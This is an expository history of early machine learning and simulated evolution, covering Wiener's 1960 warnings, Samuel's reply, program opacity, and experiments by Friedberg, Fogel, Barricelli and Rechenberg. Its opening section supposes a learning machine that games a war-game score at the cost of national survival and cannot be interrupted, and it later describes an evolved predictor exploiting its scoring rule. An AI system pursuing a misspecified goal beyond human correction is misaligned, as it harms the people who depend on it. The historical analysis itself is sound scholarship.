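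Wiener then pointed out that an off switch is not enough, because people rely on feedback to act, and an operator must be able to tell when the machine is going wrong. He compared an operator who cannot tell to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position.

His main example was a draughts program developed at IBM. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, with a fixed weight for each factor. A learning machine also stops from time to time to calculate, from the record of past games, which weights would have best matched the wins.

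Suppose the machine counts 5 points for each piece it is ahead and 1 point for each extra move it has available. Taking a piece would put it one piece ahead but three moves behind, which scores 5 − 3 = 2. Another choice keeps the pieces level and gives it one extra move, which scores 1, so the machine takes the piece. If it then uses the record of past games to raise the weight on moves from 1 to 4, the scores become −7 and 4, and it leaves the piece alone. The programmer chose the factors and the method of revising the weights, but did not decide that the machine should leave that piece.

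Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines were clearly better at draughts than the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, mostly because they used one strategy from start to finish. He accepted that their list of factors might be rigid, but thought they showed originality even in how they weighted those factors. He concluded that with this kind of programming, designers and operators lack an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

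Wiener thought that people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for winning did not match what we really want, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener added the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment for his son's death. Wiener had been using such stories for years. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he warned in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* that machines would do what we ask and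 not what we ought to ask. In the *Science* article he concluded that, if we cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, we need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

The bottle factory shows what a badly chosen purpose can do, but it has little to do with speed or opacity, since the owner could have counted his unsold bottles at any time in those six months. The war machine supports the argument much better because its designers might not understand its policy, its score might be wrong, and it could act before anyone had time to object.

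The conclusion also applies only where people cannot interfere, so Wiener's argument allows them to slow the machine down or make it stop for approval instead. But an army that bought a fast machine because its enemy had one would be reluctant to do this. Making sure the machine has the right purpose is also difficult. Wiener said that war and business, unlike noughts and crosses, have no complete theory, so nobody can go through all the possible outcomes beforehand and say which are acceptable. He did not offer a method for checking the purpose.

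A weaker argument in the article compares machines to slaves. Wiener claimed that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and imagined a clever Greek philosopher dominating the less intelligent Roman who owned him. But the philosopher had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him. We would need a separate reason to think a machine will have wishes its makers did not give it. The main argument works without this assumption, because a machine with no wishes of its own can still pursue a badly stated purpose.

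The article attracted a lot of attention. One newspaper ran the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", and Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines. Decades later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, noted that it overlapped strongly with what people there were writing about the risks of AI.

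### Samuel's reply and programs found by search

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the draughts program that Wiener used to support his argument. Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extracts printed in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He also held that the machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

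This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, but not to the argument about purposes. Wiener's genies are dangerous because they take their instructions literally. The two men agreed that a machine that carries out its programmer's intentions as specified in advance will also carry out badly specified ones.

Samuel's claim about what comes out of a machine is ambiguous. It could mean that the program and its inputs determine everything the machine does, which was true of his draughts player. It could also mean that the programmer foresees everything the machine does, but the draughts player was a counterexample because it could beat Samuel. Good thought the saying that a computer does only what people program it to do was becoming less convincing for similar reasons. He mentioned a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which treats the triangle and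 its mirror image as two triangles and shows that they match. Good counted it among the computer proofs that were better than the programmers would have thought of themselves.

Samuel also wrote that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Turing had taken the second possibility seriously. He compared explaining the mind to peeling an onion, where each mechanical function we explain is a skin we remove, and there may be nothing inside the last one. If that is right, a person's aims also come from heredity and experience. Knowing that a machine's aims came from somewhere else would then not help us judge whether the machine was safe.

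Samuel's reply is harder to defend if evolutionary search found the program, because a person writes the rules of the search but nobody specifies how the winning program should do its task. Samuel could still fairly answer that no will or magic has entered, since even the random changes follow rules that a person wrote, and that the score expresses the programmer's intention.

But a score may not determine which machine the programmer gets. In the earlier example based on Fogel's work, one machine predicted the series 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 perfectly by giving 0 after two 1s in a row and 1 otherwise. A machine that ignores its input and repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0 would do equally well. If a single 1 then goes missing from the series, the first machine makes one mistake and recovers, while the second gets two out of every three predictions wrong from then on. The programmer may care a great deal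 about this difference, but both machines had the same score, so chance decided which one the search found.

Samuel's reply therefore holds as a denial that machines have a mysterious will of their own, but it does not show that a machine will do what its programmer wanted. This is easier to see with evolutionary search, although Samuel's own program has a similar problem, because different weights can fit the same past games and lead to different moves in new ones.

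Samuel did not change his mind. In comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writing as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". The good record of computers up to 1981 counts against anyone who expected an early catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about fast learning machines that nobody can interrupt because, as Samuel noted, computers had mainly been used to store and process information.

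Samuel also objected to blaming the computer for human failings. This is hardly a disagreement with Wiener, because giving a machine the wrong purpose is a human failing. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who did not realise what machines could and could not do.

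### Black boxes and patched programs

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long essay on the future of technology, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem considered deliberately giving up understanding of how thinking machines work. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* recounts how he was impressed that perceptrons with randomly connected parts could learn to recognise digits and letters through a fairly simple procedure. He also argued that since blind evolution had produced human intelligence, there was no reason people could not imitate or improve on the process.

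In the same book, Lem observed that no single person understands all the devices a modern society uses, although somebody understands each of them. He expected cybernetics to change this by producing "black boxes" that nobody understood, which might regulate production or transport. The designers of such a box would need it to turn inputs into the right outputs, but they would not need to know how it did so.

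This is reasonable if people can test the box well enough. For the list of steps that sorts eight numbers, 256 tests are enough, because a theorem guarantees that a list that passes them will sort any other input correctly. A regulator with only 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion possible input patterns, and no similar theorem covers an economy. The regulator's users would rely on its record, as Turing's teacher does, and conditions might change in a way the record does not cover.

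Lem's boxes could be products of training or evolution, but in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily Formulated Ideas* (1967), Marvin Minsky argued that people can also stop understanding programs written by hand. As they add fixes they only partly understand, they lose track of the details and can no longer predict what the program will do. He expected several programmers to work separately on the same large program, each testing it on different examples. The program might improve while none of them understood all of it. Minsky thought it was therefore wrong to say that a program does only what its programmer told it to do, since no single person is the programmer.

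This happens because the number of pairs of fixes that might interfere grows much faster than the number of fixes. Twenty fixes form 190 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Each fix may be perfectly clear to the person who wrote it, but nobody has time to examine all the pairs, let alone the larger combinations.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought society already depended on programs that people did not understand. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described very large systems that teams had built over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use. People then relied on the systems' decisions without knowing the rules behind them. They also became afraid to change the rules, because a substantial change could break the whole system and they might not be able to repair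 it. Wiener had argued that people would lack time to understand the machine, but the institutions Weizenbaum described could use the same program for years and still not understand it.

Minsky and Weizenbaum gave their opinions as experts but did not measure how many programs had reached this state. If they were right about even a few, a program can become opaque without being evolved or trained. The remedy may differ, though. Somebody once had a reason for each part of a hand-written program, and a patient reader may be able to recover it from old notes or by asking the author. A part of an evolved program may be there only because it improved the score or happened to be in a candidate that survived, in which case nobody ever had a reason for it.

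## Experiments with evolved programs, 1953 to 1970

Before 1953, nobody had evolved anything on a computer, so people arguing about evolved machines had no examples to cite. Over the next seventeen years, a few people tried it on very small tasks, such as combining two bits or predicting the next symbol in a series, and some got poor results even on these. The failures show which conditions a search needs to make progress.

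### Friedberg's learning machine

Friedberg wrote in 1958 that machines would be more useful if they could learn to do tasks for which nobody had given them a precise method. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler computer and had a learning procedure write programs for it. Each program had 64 instructions in numbered locations and worked on single bits. In one task, AND, the program had to read two bits from storage and put a 1 in a certain place if both were 1, and a 0 otherwise.

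A programmer could do this in a few lines. Friedberg's procedure started from random instructions, and the only information it received was whether each answer was right. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The computer keeps two candidate instructions for each location. One of the two is active, and the 64 active instructions make up the current program.
2. The computer runs this program on some input bits and checks the answer.
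3. If the answer is right, every active instruction gets a higher "success number", a tally of the successes it has taken part in.
4. If the answer is wrong, the computer picks a location and compares its two candidates. If the idle one has the better record, it becomes the active one.
5. From time to time, the computer replaces a candidate with a new random instruction.

Friedberg hoped that each location would end up with the instruction "most often associated with a successful result". The procedure has variation, scoring and selection, but it selects among single instructions for each place in one program, whereas most evolutionary searches select among whole programs.

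Friedberg said the first results showed limited success. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a paper given at a computer conference the following year, was more critical. It reported that the machine had made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine, and that combining two such tasks would make the search far longer.

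In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field, Minsky reported that the machine did learn to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would. A computer that repeatedly filled all 64 locations at random and tested the result, starting afresh each time, would therefore have finished much sooner. If this figure and the several hundred thousand errors refer to similar runs, random guessing would have needed only a few hundred tries.

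Learning can be slower than guessing. Suppose that one program in 500 works. Each program picked at random then has a 1 in 500 chance of working, regardless of earlier failures. A search that changes one instruction at a time mostly tests close relatives of a program that has just failed, and many of them fail for the same reason. If the program never writes anything in the answer location, for instance, changing some other instruction will usually leave that fault in place.

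### Plateaus and the problem of credit

Minsky called this difficulty the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. The simplest way to improve something step by step is hill-climbing, in which a search tries small changes and moves in whichever direction raises the score. Minsky thought its great virtue was that the effort of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of things that can vary. But hill-climbing needs a score that changes fairly smoothly. On difficult problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to the score or a very large one, so the search wanders on flat ground, where its steps don't show which direction is better.

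Minsky agreed with the common worry that a hill-climber could get stuck on a low peak and miss a higher one nearby, but he thought the more basic trouble on really hard problems was finding any significant peak at all. Friedberg and two colleagues at IBM also blamed plateaus for part of their machine's failure, since changing one instruction at a time was too small a step to cross them.

Minsky's other objection was about credit assignment, the problem of deciding which parts of a complex system were responsible for a success or failure. Friedberg's machine credited individual instructions, but an instruction is seldom good or bad by itself.

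A made-up program with only two locations shows why. The first location can hold either "copy input 1 to the scratch cell" or "copy input 2 to the scratch cell". The second can hold either "answer 1 if the scratch cell and input 1 are both 1, otherwise 0" or the same instruction with input 2. Two of the four possible programs use both inputs and compute AND perfectly. The other two use the same input twice, so they just output that input, which is the right answer for three of the four pairs of bits.

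Each of these instructions appears in one perfect program and one faulty program. If the computer tries all the programs and inputs equally often, each instruction will have been part of a right answer 7 times out of 8. Their success numbers will be equal, so the computer can't use them to choose between the instructions, even though it has already run two perfect programs. It could separate them by holding one location fixed while it tested the other. That is easy with two locations, but when Friedberg's machine tested one location, any of the 63 others might change.

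The AND task also rewards programs that do nothing useful. A program that always answers 0 is right for three of the four pairs of bits, and each right answer raises the success number of every instruction in the program.

Minsky gives a model of reinforcement that helps explain why more trials don't necessarily solve this. Let p be the probability of a certain choice, and let θ be a number between 0 and 1. After a success, p becomes θp + (1 − θ), and after a failure it becomes θp. With θ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, one success raises p to 0.55, a second raises it to 0.595, and a failure then lowers it to about 0.536. Over many trials, p becomes an average of past results in which recent ones count most. Averaging reduces noise, but the average for an instruction that does nothing is still the success rate of the programs that contain it.

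The same problem arises whenever one result depends on many decisions. Minsky asked what would happen if winning a game of chess involved a million decisions and each received a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work if the decisions were nearly independent, but that machines whose decisions are independent can solve only weak problems. When decisions depend on one another, he expected the running times to become "fantastic". He quoted Allen Newell, who co-wrote an early program that proved theorems in logic. Newell doubted that a machine could learn anything in a reasonable time if the only information it got from each game was whether it had won, lost or drawn.

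Arthur Samuel's draughts program avoided much of this difficulty because it could learn at every move instead of waiting for the end of the game. As Minsky describes it, the program scored a position directly, then looked several moves ahead and calculated a second score from what it found. The difference between the two scores showed how far off the first had been. If the program scored a position at +3 and looking ahead gave +1, the first score was too high by 2, and the program could adjust its weights at once.

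Minsky concluded that credit for a working program should go to groups of instructions that do a job together. He also concluded that a learning system needs a series of gradually harder problems, so that it can build each solution from earlier ones. The only alternatives he saw were to give the machine advanced abilities at the start or to rely on a search as enormous as the one in the history of life. He suspected that even natural evolution had needed special machinery, and he thought that the recombination of chromosomes helps to keep together groups of genes that solve part of a problem.

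This is a strong argument against rewarding separate instructions, but a weaker one against evolutionary search, which can score whole programs and copy the best ones without identifying which instructions were responsible. Such a search avoids the false credit in the example above because it would keep a perfect program once it found one. But it still has to find that program, and if nearly all the others score the same, it may do no better than chance.

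### The attempt to rescue the machine

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the original procedure. They changed how the machine generated programs and how it gave credit, and they tried "priming" it with some useful instructions at the start. Minsky reported that these changes improved the machine's performance to only a little worse than chance.

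To test whether the success numbers helped, the three men compared their machines with others that had no scoring mechanism. The machines with scoring generally did better, and the men concluded that such a mechanism could provide a basis for a learning machine. Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had merely made the search take larger and more random steps, so that it got off the plateaus and behaved more like guessing. Before he accepted that the machine was learning, he wanted it to at least beat chance.

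Minsky and Friedberg's group could both be right, because they made different comparisons. Suppose guessing takes 1,000 tries, a machine without scoring takes 3,000, and the same machine with scoring takes 1,500. Scoring has halved the work, as Friedberg and colleagues might say, but guessing still takes fewer tries. A method has to pass Minsky's test of beating guessing to be of practical use. Comparing the machine with and without scoring is still worthwhile, because it can show whether one part of a method helps even when the whole method is bad.

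The clearest success in the 1959 paper came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty. Minsky called this a real success but pointed out that the demonstration used no reinforcement. The result supports his view that learning systems need to build on the solutions to smaller problems. It also leaves open who should divide the problem, and if a person has to find and order the parts, that person has already done much of the design.

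Newell and Simon (1958) wrote an eight-page comment on Friedberg's machine within three months of its publication. The IBM work continued for a while in another form. Dunham, Fridshal and Fridshal (1963), in *Design by natural selection*, connected the subject with research on multipurpose logical devices, circuit elements that can each do several jobs.

### Fogel's predicting machines

Lawrence Fogel's group in San Diego chose the task of predicting the next symbol in a series, which gave the search much more information to guide it. The American Society for Cybernetics lists a 1964 paper, "An Evolutionary Prediction Technique", from two years before the group's book. The group ran its experiments on an IBM 7094.

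A finite-state machine is small enough to describe in words. Suppose one has two states, A and B, and starts in A. Whenever it reads a symbol, it predicts the next one and may change state:

- In A, if it reads 0, it predicts 1 and stays in A.
- In A, if it reads 1, it predicts 1 and moves to B.
- In B, if it reads 0, it predicts 0 and moves to A.
- In B, if it reads 1, it predicts 1 and stays in B.

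On the series 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, it makes eight predictions:

| Symbol read | State | Prediction | Actual next symbol | Result | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 0 | wrong | A |
| 0 | A | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | right | B |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 | wrong | B |
| 0 | B | 0 | 0 | right | A |
| 0 | A | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | right | B |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 | wrong | B |

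The machine gets 5 out of 8 predictions right. Fogel, Owens and Walsh let the computer mutate a machine in five ways: change an output, redirect a move from one state to another, add a state, delete a state or change the starting state. Suppose a mutation changes the last of the four rules so that the machine predicts 0. It then gets 7 right and misses only the first. If a second mutation makes the machine start in state B, it gets all 8 right.

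Other mutations are harmful or do nothing. If a mutation makes the perfect machine stay in state B after reading a 0 there, its score falls from 8 to 4. A new state has no effect until some rule leads to it, but later mutations can make use of it.

This search is much easier than Friedberg's because each symbol in the series is a separate test. A machine can be slightly better than its parent, and many small changes affect only some of the predictions. The example is also tiny. Each of the four rules has two possible outputs and two possible destinations, and there are two possible starting states, which makes 4⁴ × 2 = 512 different machines. A patient person could test them all, so finding a good one is not impressive in itself. With five states, there are 50 billion possible machines.

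Fogel's group also tested their machines on symbols that had not been used to select them. The computer evolved machines on the series so far, used the best one to predict the next symbol, then added the real symbol to the series and repeated the process. This is a fair test because a machine that had merely memorised the past would do badly whenever the future was different.

In their best-known experiment, the series had a 1 for each prime and a 0 for every other whole number, so it began 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 for the numbers from one to seven. Machines gained points for correct predictions and lost a small amount for each state they had. The search eventually settled on a machine with a single state that always predicted 0, which scored well under these rules. Only 168 of the first 1,000 whole numbers are prime, so the machine would be right about 83 per cent of them, and it would do even better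 on larger numbers because primes become rarer.

The group then increased the reward for correctly predicting a prime. The new machines learned to treat numbers divisible by 2 or 3 as not prime. In one later part of the series, which contained 65 primes, they called all 65 prime along with 67 numbers that were not. Applying that rule to the numbers from 151 to 546, and calling all the others prime, gives exactly the same result, because 132 numbers in that range are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. A machine can follow this rule without any arithmetic by cycling through six states.

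More time could have improved these machines, but no finite-state machine can predict the primes perfectly. If one predicted every symbol correctly, each symbol it read would be the one it had just predicted. Because it has a fixed number of states, it would eventually return to an earlier state with the same symbol to read, and from then on it would repeat the same cycle for ever. The primes do not repeat like this, because the gaps between them become as long as we like. A better predictor of primes would need a different notation, which the people running the search would have to choose.

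The experiment supports Fogel's claim that selection can find regularities nobody programmed in. It is much weaker evidence for his larger ambition, that selection could produce intelligence. Divisibility by 2 and 3 is a simple repeating pattern, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a machine that finds such a pattern can then form a concept of division.

### Barricelli's number organisms

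Friedberg and Fogel both began with a task, but Nils Aall Barricelli, who started several years before them, wanted to find out what evolution would do without one. He was a physics lecturer in Oslo interested in symbiogenesis, the theory that a cell's genes come from virus-like organisms that were once independent. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he tried the theory by hand on graph paper before joining von Neumann's group in Princeton as a visitor in January 1953. He worked there at night, when the group's computer was free from defence calculations, and returned for more experiments in 1954 and 1956.

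His world was a strip of squares, each empty or holding a small whole number, positive or negative. In the simplest version, the computer copied each number at each step into the square that many places away, in one direction if the number was positive and in the other if it was negative. If positive numbers moved right, for example, a 3 in the first square and a 1 in the third would both be copied into the fourth. When two numbers collided like this, the computer put a different number in the square, which served as a mutation.

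These numbers reproduced and mutated, and the strip could settle into a stable state adapted to its conditions. But Barricelli was disappointed, because however long he waited, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". Reproduction and inherited mutation, which he had considered the bare necessities of Darwinian evolution, were not enough to produce complexity.

He therefore changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby, which also determined where the copy went. A number could no longer last long by itself. Groups of numbers that helped one another to reproduce formed spontaneously, and he called them symbioorganisms. They exchanged parts and repaired damage, and some of them became parasites. In runs of thousands of generations, one dominant species followed another.

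In Barricelli's experiments, a group survived if it kept reproducing under the rules of the strip, with no fitness function to select which groups to keep. To test for improvement, he made successful species from his runs compete, and he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. This is a real result about evolution, but a group that is good at surviving on a strip of numbers is not obviously any closer to thinking.

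Barricelli later asked whether such groups could also learn a task. In experiments on an IBM 704 at New York University in 1959 and 1960, two symbioorganisms competing for the same square now played Tac Tix, a game in which two players take turns removing pieces from a board. The result determined which of them got the square. He read sixteen consecutive numbers in each organism as its strategy for the game.

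In several of the 1960 runs, the share of organisms that played with any measurable skill went up. Even by this low standard, results varied between runs. In at least one, a parasite evolved and disrupted its host's further improvement. Barricelli thought the results were important for biology because they showed that organisms given something to act on would learn to use it in ways that helped them survive. He did not claim that the results had much practical value.

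The parasite illustrates a general difficulty with using survival to teach a task. Selection favours whatever spreads, and the rules of the strip allowed organisms to spread by means other than playing well. The *From Idea to Reality* chapter also reports a more recent objection, that a fixed game limited what could evolve because it did not evolve with the players. Barricelli seems to have been aware of this limit. In 1987, aged 75, he proposed organisms that could evolve parts such as membranes and use them to control their surroundings, but he left it to a future programmer to try.

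### Poker and the value of crossing

Barricelli returned to games in a 1967 study with Jon Reed and Robert Toombs, which used a computer to evolve strategies for a simplified form of poker. David Fogel (1998), Lawrence Fogel's son, reviewed it as an example of early work that the field had forgotten.

Poker is a good test for evolution because a strategy's value depends on how the other players play. Bluffing with a bad hand makes money if the others fold whenever somebody bets, but loses money if they always call. The players in the study evolved together, so a strategy that did well in one generation might do badly against the different opponents in a later one. The study also used self-adaptation, in which the settings that control mutation are inherited and can evolve.

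Another question was whether recombination, or crossing, helps, which depends on whether the parts of a strategy have separate effects. Suppose a strategy has two settings, each 0 or 1, and scores a point for every 1. The parents 1 0 and 0 1 both score 1. A child that takes its first setting from 1 0 and its second from 0 1 is 1 1, which combines the good part of each parent and scores 2.

Suppose a strategy scores a point only if its two settings match. The parents 0 0 and 1 1 both score, but a child that takes one setting from each will be 0 1 or 1 0 and score nothing. Biologists call this dependence between settings epistasis. Poker has a lot of it, because how often a player should bluff depends on how that player bets with a good hand.

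According to Fogel's summary, the study's results indicate that crossing works best when there is little epistasis, and both theoretical analysis and later experiments support this. The finding makes Minsky's suggestion about chromosomes harder to apply. Recombination can bring together solutions to different parts of a problem, but it can also break up combinations that work. It helps only if the notation keeps related settings together or the settings are largely independent. Someone evolving a program cannot count on either condition, because a program's instructions usually depend heavily on one another.

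### Rechenberg's plate

In the mid-1960s, Ingo Rechenberg, an engineering student at the Technical University of Berlin, evolved the shape of a plate in a wind tunnel. This was the most convincing success of the period, though it did not need a computer and had nothing to do with intelligence. The plate had six strips joined by five hinges, and each hinge could be set at 51 angles, which gave 51⁵ possible shapes, or about 345 million. Testing them all at one per minute would take more than 650 years.

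Rechenberg started with the plate folded into a zigzag. He chose small changes to the hinges at random, set the plate to the new shape and measured its drag. He kept the new shape if it had less drag and otherwise went back to the old one. After a few hundred trials, the plate was almost flat.

Ingo Rechenberg already knew that a flat plate lying along the wind has the least drag, so he could tell whether his evolutionary method had found the right answer. He and his fellow students then used similar methods on problems whose answers they did not know, and their approach became known as the evolution strategy.

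Rechenberg's procedure was even simpler than Friedberg's, but it succeeded because his problem had the kind of score that Minsky said hill-climbing requires. Turning a hinge by a few degrees changes the drag a little, and the experimenter can learn something useful from whether the drag rises or falls. Changing one instruction in a computer program can have no effect or can stop the whole program from working. A good result with a plate is therefore weak evidence of how well evolution would work on programs.

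### How much these experiments could show about opacity

The systems in these experiments were too small to test whether people can understand evolved machines, because their makers could usually read everything that had evolved. A program for AND has only four possible pairs of inputs, so four runs show every answer it will give if it always starts from the same state. Fogel's best prime predictor had one state and always gave the same answer, and Rechenberg could see the shape of his plate.

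Friedberg's programs were a promising place to look for a small system that matches no human plan, because AND needs only a few instructions and a 64-instruction program leaves plenty of room for useless or roundabout ones. Tracing a successful program by hand to see whether its steps formed a recognisable plan would have given early evidence about opacity. But Friedberg's critics and defenders were mainly interested in how long the machine took to succeed, and Minsky's discussion does not cover how the successful programs worked.

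Barricelli's organisms come closest to being an exception. He wrote every rule of the strip and could inspect every number on it, but he still had to run the computer to find out which species would take over or whether a parasite would appear. However, a strip filled in by hand could have been just as hard to predict. For Tac Tix, he also invented the method for translating an organism's sixteen numbers into moves, so he could work out how any organism would play, but this would not necessarily tell him why its moves won.

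## How much search would intelligence take?

Friedberg's machine made several hundred thousand errors before it learned a task involving two bits. We can't scale that number up to estimate how much search it would take to evolve an intelligent machine, because the amount depends heavily on whether the search can keep its partial successes.

### Blind search and search in stages

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the expected number of trials. The first trial fails with probability 1 − p, and the search then starts again. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If one program in 200,000 works, a blind search takes 200,000 trials on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing in that many trials.

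In *Some experiments in machine learning*, Howard Campaigne of American University used simple probability to argue that Friedberg's method could not cope with larger tasks. If a program has to do two unrelated jobs, and one random attempt in 200,000 succeeds at each, a search that tests only whether the program does both needs about 200,000 × 200,000 trials, or 40 billion. A search that can solve one job, keep the solution and then start on the other needs about 400,000. For ten such jobs, the totals are about 10⁵³ and two million. Campaigne thought that a task made of two like Friedberg's might take a million hours of computer time, which is more than a century.

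Campaigne also had a computer write random programs to copy a word from one place in its memory to another. In one experiment there were 2⁹⁶ possible programs, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Yet such searches usually took only a few thousand trials, and he estimated that about one program in 4,096 worked. The difficulty of a search therefore depends on the proportion of programs that work rather than on the total number.

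In another set of forty runs, the programs had only two instructions. The quickest run took 20 trials and the slowest 3,198, with an average of about 721. For a blind search with that average, we would expect the quickest of forty runs to take about 18 trials and the slowest about 3,100. The process therefore looks very much like guessing, although Campaigne called it learning.

Campaigne then compared ways of changing a program that had failed. Rewriting all of it produced about 2,500 errors before a success, and rewriting one instruction at a time took about 6,000 trials. Choosing the instruction by a simplified version of Friedberg's success numbers took more than 100,000. Like Minsky two years later, Campaigne objected to giving credit to single lines of code, but he worried that organising the program into larger units would build in the answer. He hoped instead to make new programs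 from pieces of two successful ones, so that the trials needed for each requirement would add rather than multiply.

### Ashby's amplifier and Bremermann's limit

The British psychiatrist Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, was more hopeful about search. He argued that intelligence is basically selection, and compared his proposed machine to a steam engine, in which a person uses a little power at the controls to direct a lot of power from the fuel. Random variation would take the place of the fuel. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* quotes his remark that any random sequence, "if long enough, will contain all the answers". A person would decide what counts as an answer, and the machine would search the possibilities until it found one.

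An intelligence amplifier that selects answers from a random sequence could be useful because people can often recognise an answer that they could not easily find. Anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors takes longer. The difficulty is the length of the random sequence. If there are a million possible answers and each test rules out half of those left, 20 tests are enough. If each test rules out only one, the search takes about 500,000 tests on average. The amplifier therefore needs somebody to supply tests that rule out many answers at once.

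In 1962 Hans Bremermann, a Berkeley mathematician who was also experimenting with simulated evolution, calculated a physical limit on searching through every possibility. A system's mass determines its total energy, by E = mc², and quantum theory limits how fast a system with a given energy can pass through distinguishable states. Bremermann concluded that no machine or organism could process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running for ten billion years, would therefore process fewer than 10⁹³ bits.

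A string of 309 bits has about 10⁹³ possible values, and Turing expected his conversational machine to need about a billion bits. Bremermann concluded that processing alone would never solve problems with so many possibilities, and that people would have to find cleverer methods.

His conclusion is correct for a search that must examine every candidate, but a search can stop at the first success, so Campaigne's computer did not have to test 2⁹⁶ programs. Making programs longer also increases the number that work, since many differ only in parts that never affect the result. Bremermann's limit would rule out a blind search for intelligence only if intelligent programs were extremely rare, and nobody knows how rare they are.

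### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained how a process without foresight could build something complex in a reasonable time. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the sub-assembly he was working on.

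Let p now be the chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, and let E(n) be the expected number of parts he must handle to complete n parts in a row. To get there, he completes n − 1 parts and tries one more, and with probability p he has to start again. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + pE(n). Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

With p = 0.01, a sub-assembly of ten takes about 10.6 parts on average. Hora makes 111 of these assemblies for each watch: 100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself.

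| Parts in the watch | Tempus handles | Hora handles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 173 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1,174 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁴⁵ | 11,747 |

For a watch of 1,000 parts, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon put the figure at about 4,000, but according to a question for MIT students, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch pointed out that his calculation is wrong. Simon counted five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts. That is about right for an interrupted attempt, but Hora completes nine attempts in ten, and each completed attempt takes ten parts. The error doesn't affect the argument, because Tempus's work still grows exponentially with the number of parts, while Hora's grows only in proportion to it.

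Simon warned against taking the number seriously as an estimate for biology, since the assumptions were unrealistic and probably understated the advantage of sub-assemblies. He also gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trying combinations at random takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can set each dial separately and needs only about 500 attempts. Simon noted that Ashby had already described this kind of search as "selection by components".

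An evolutionary search might reach intelligence if enough of the steps along the way bring detectable improvement. If none do, faster computers will hardly help. We can't tell from the mathematics which is the case.

### Where the intermediate steps come from

Hora planned his sub-assemblies, but in nature nobody plans them, and each intermediate form has to be stable or useful in its own right. An engineer can reward the intermediate steps, but this may require knowing most of the design already.

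In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, Toffoli (1999) doubted that evolution could produce complex designs to order. He used the example of evolving a camera. A score that rewards only a working camera gives no guidance for most of the search. To provide that guidance, an engineer would have to reward progress on the lens, the shutter, the light-tight case and the film transport, in a suitable order, which requires much of the knowledge that evolution was supposed to make unnecessary.

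Natural evolution, he argued, avoids this problem because it does not have to produce any particular result. Cheetahs evolved speed, but stealth might have served their ancestors just as well. Competition can also raise the standard gradually, without anyone setting a series of targets. Once some trees grow taller and capture more light, their descendants fill the forest, and a tree has to be taller still to get ahead. An engineer who wants a particular product cannot accept just any result of such competition.

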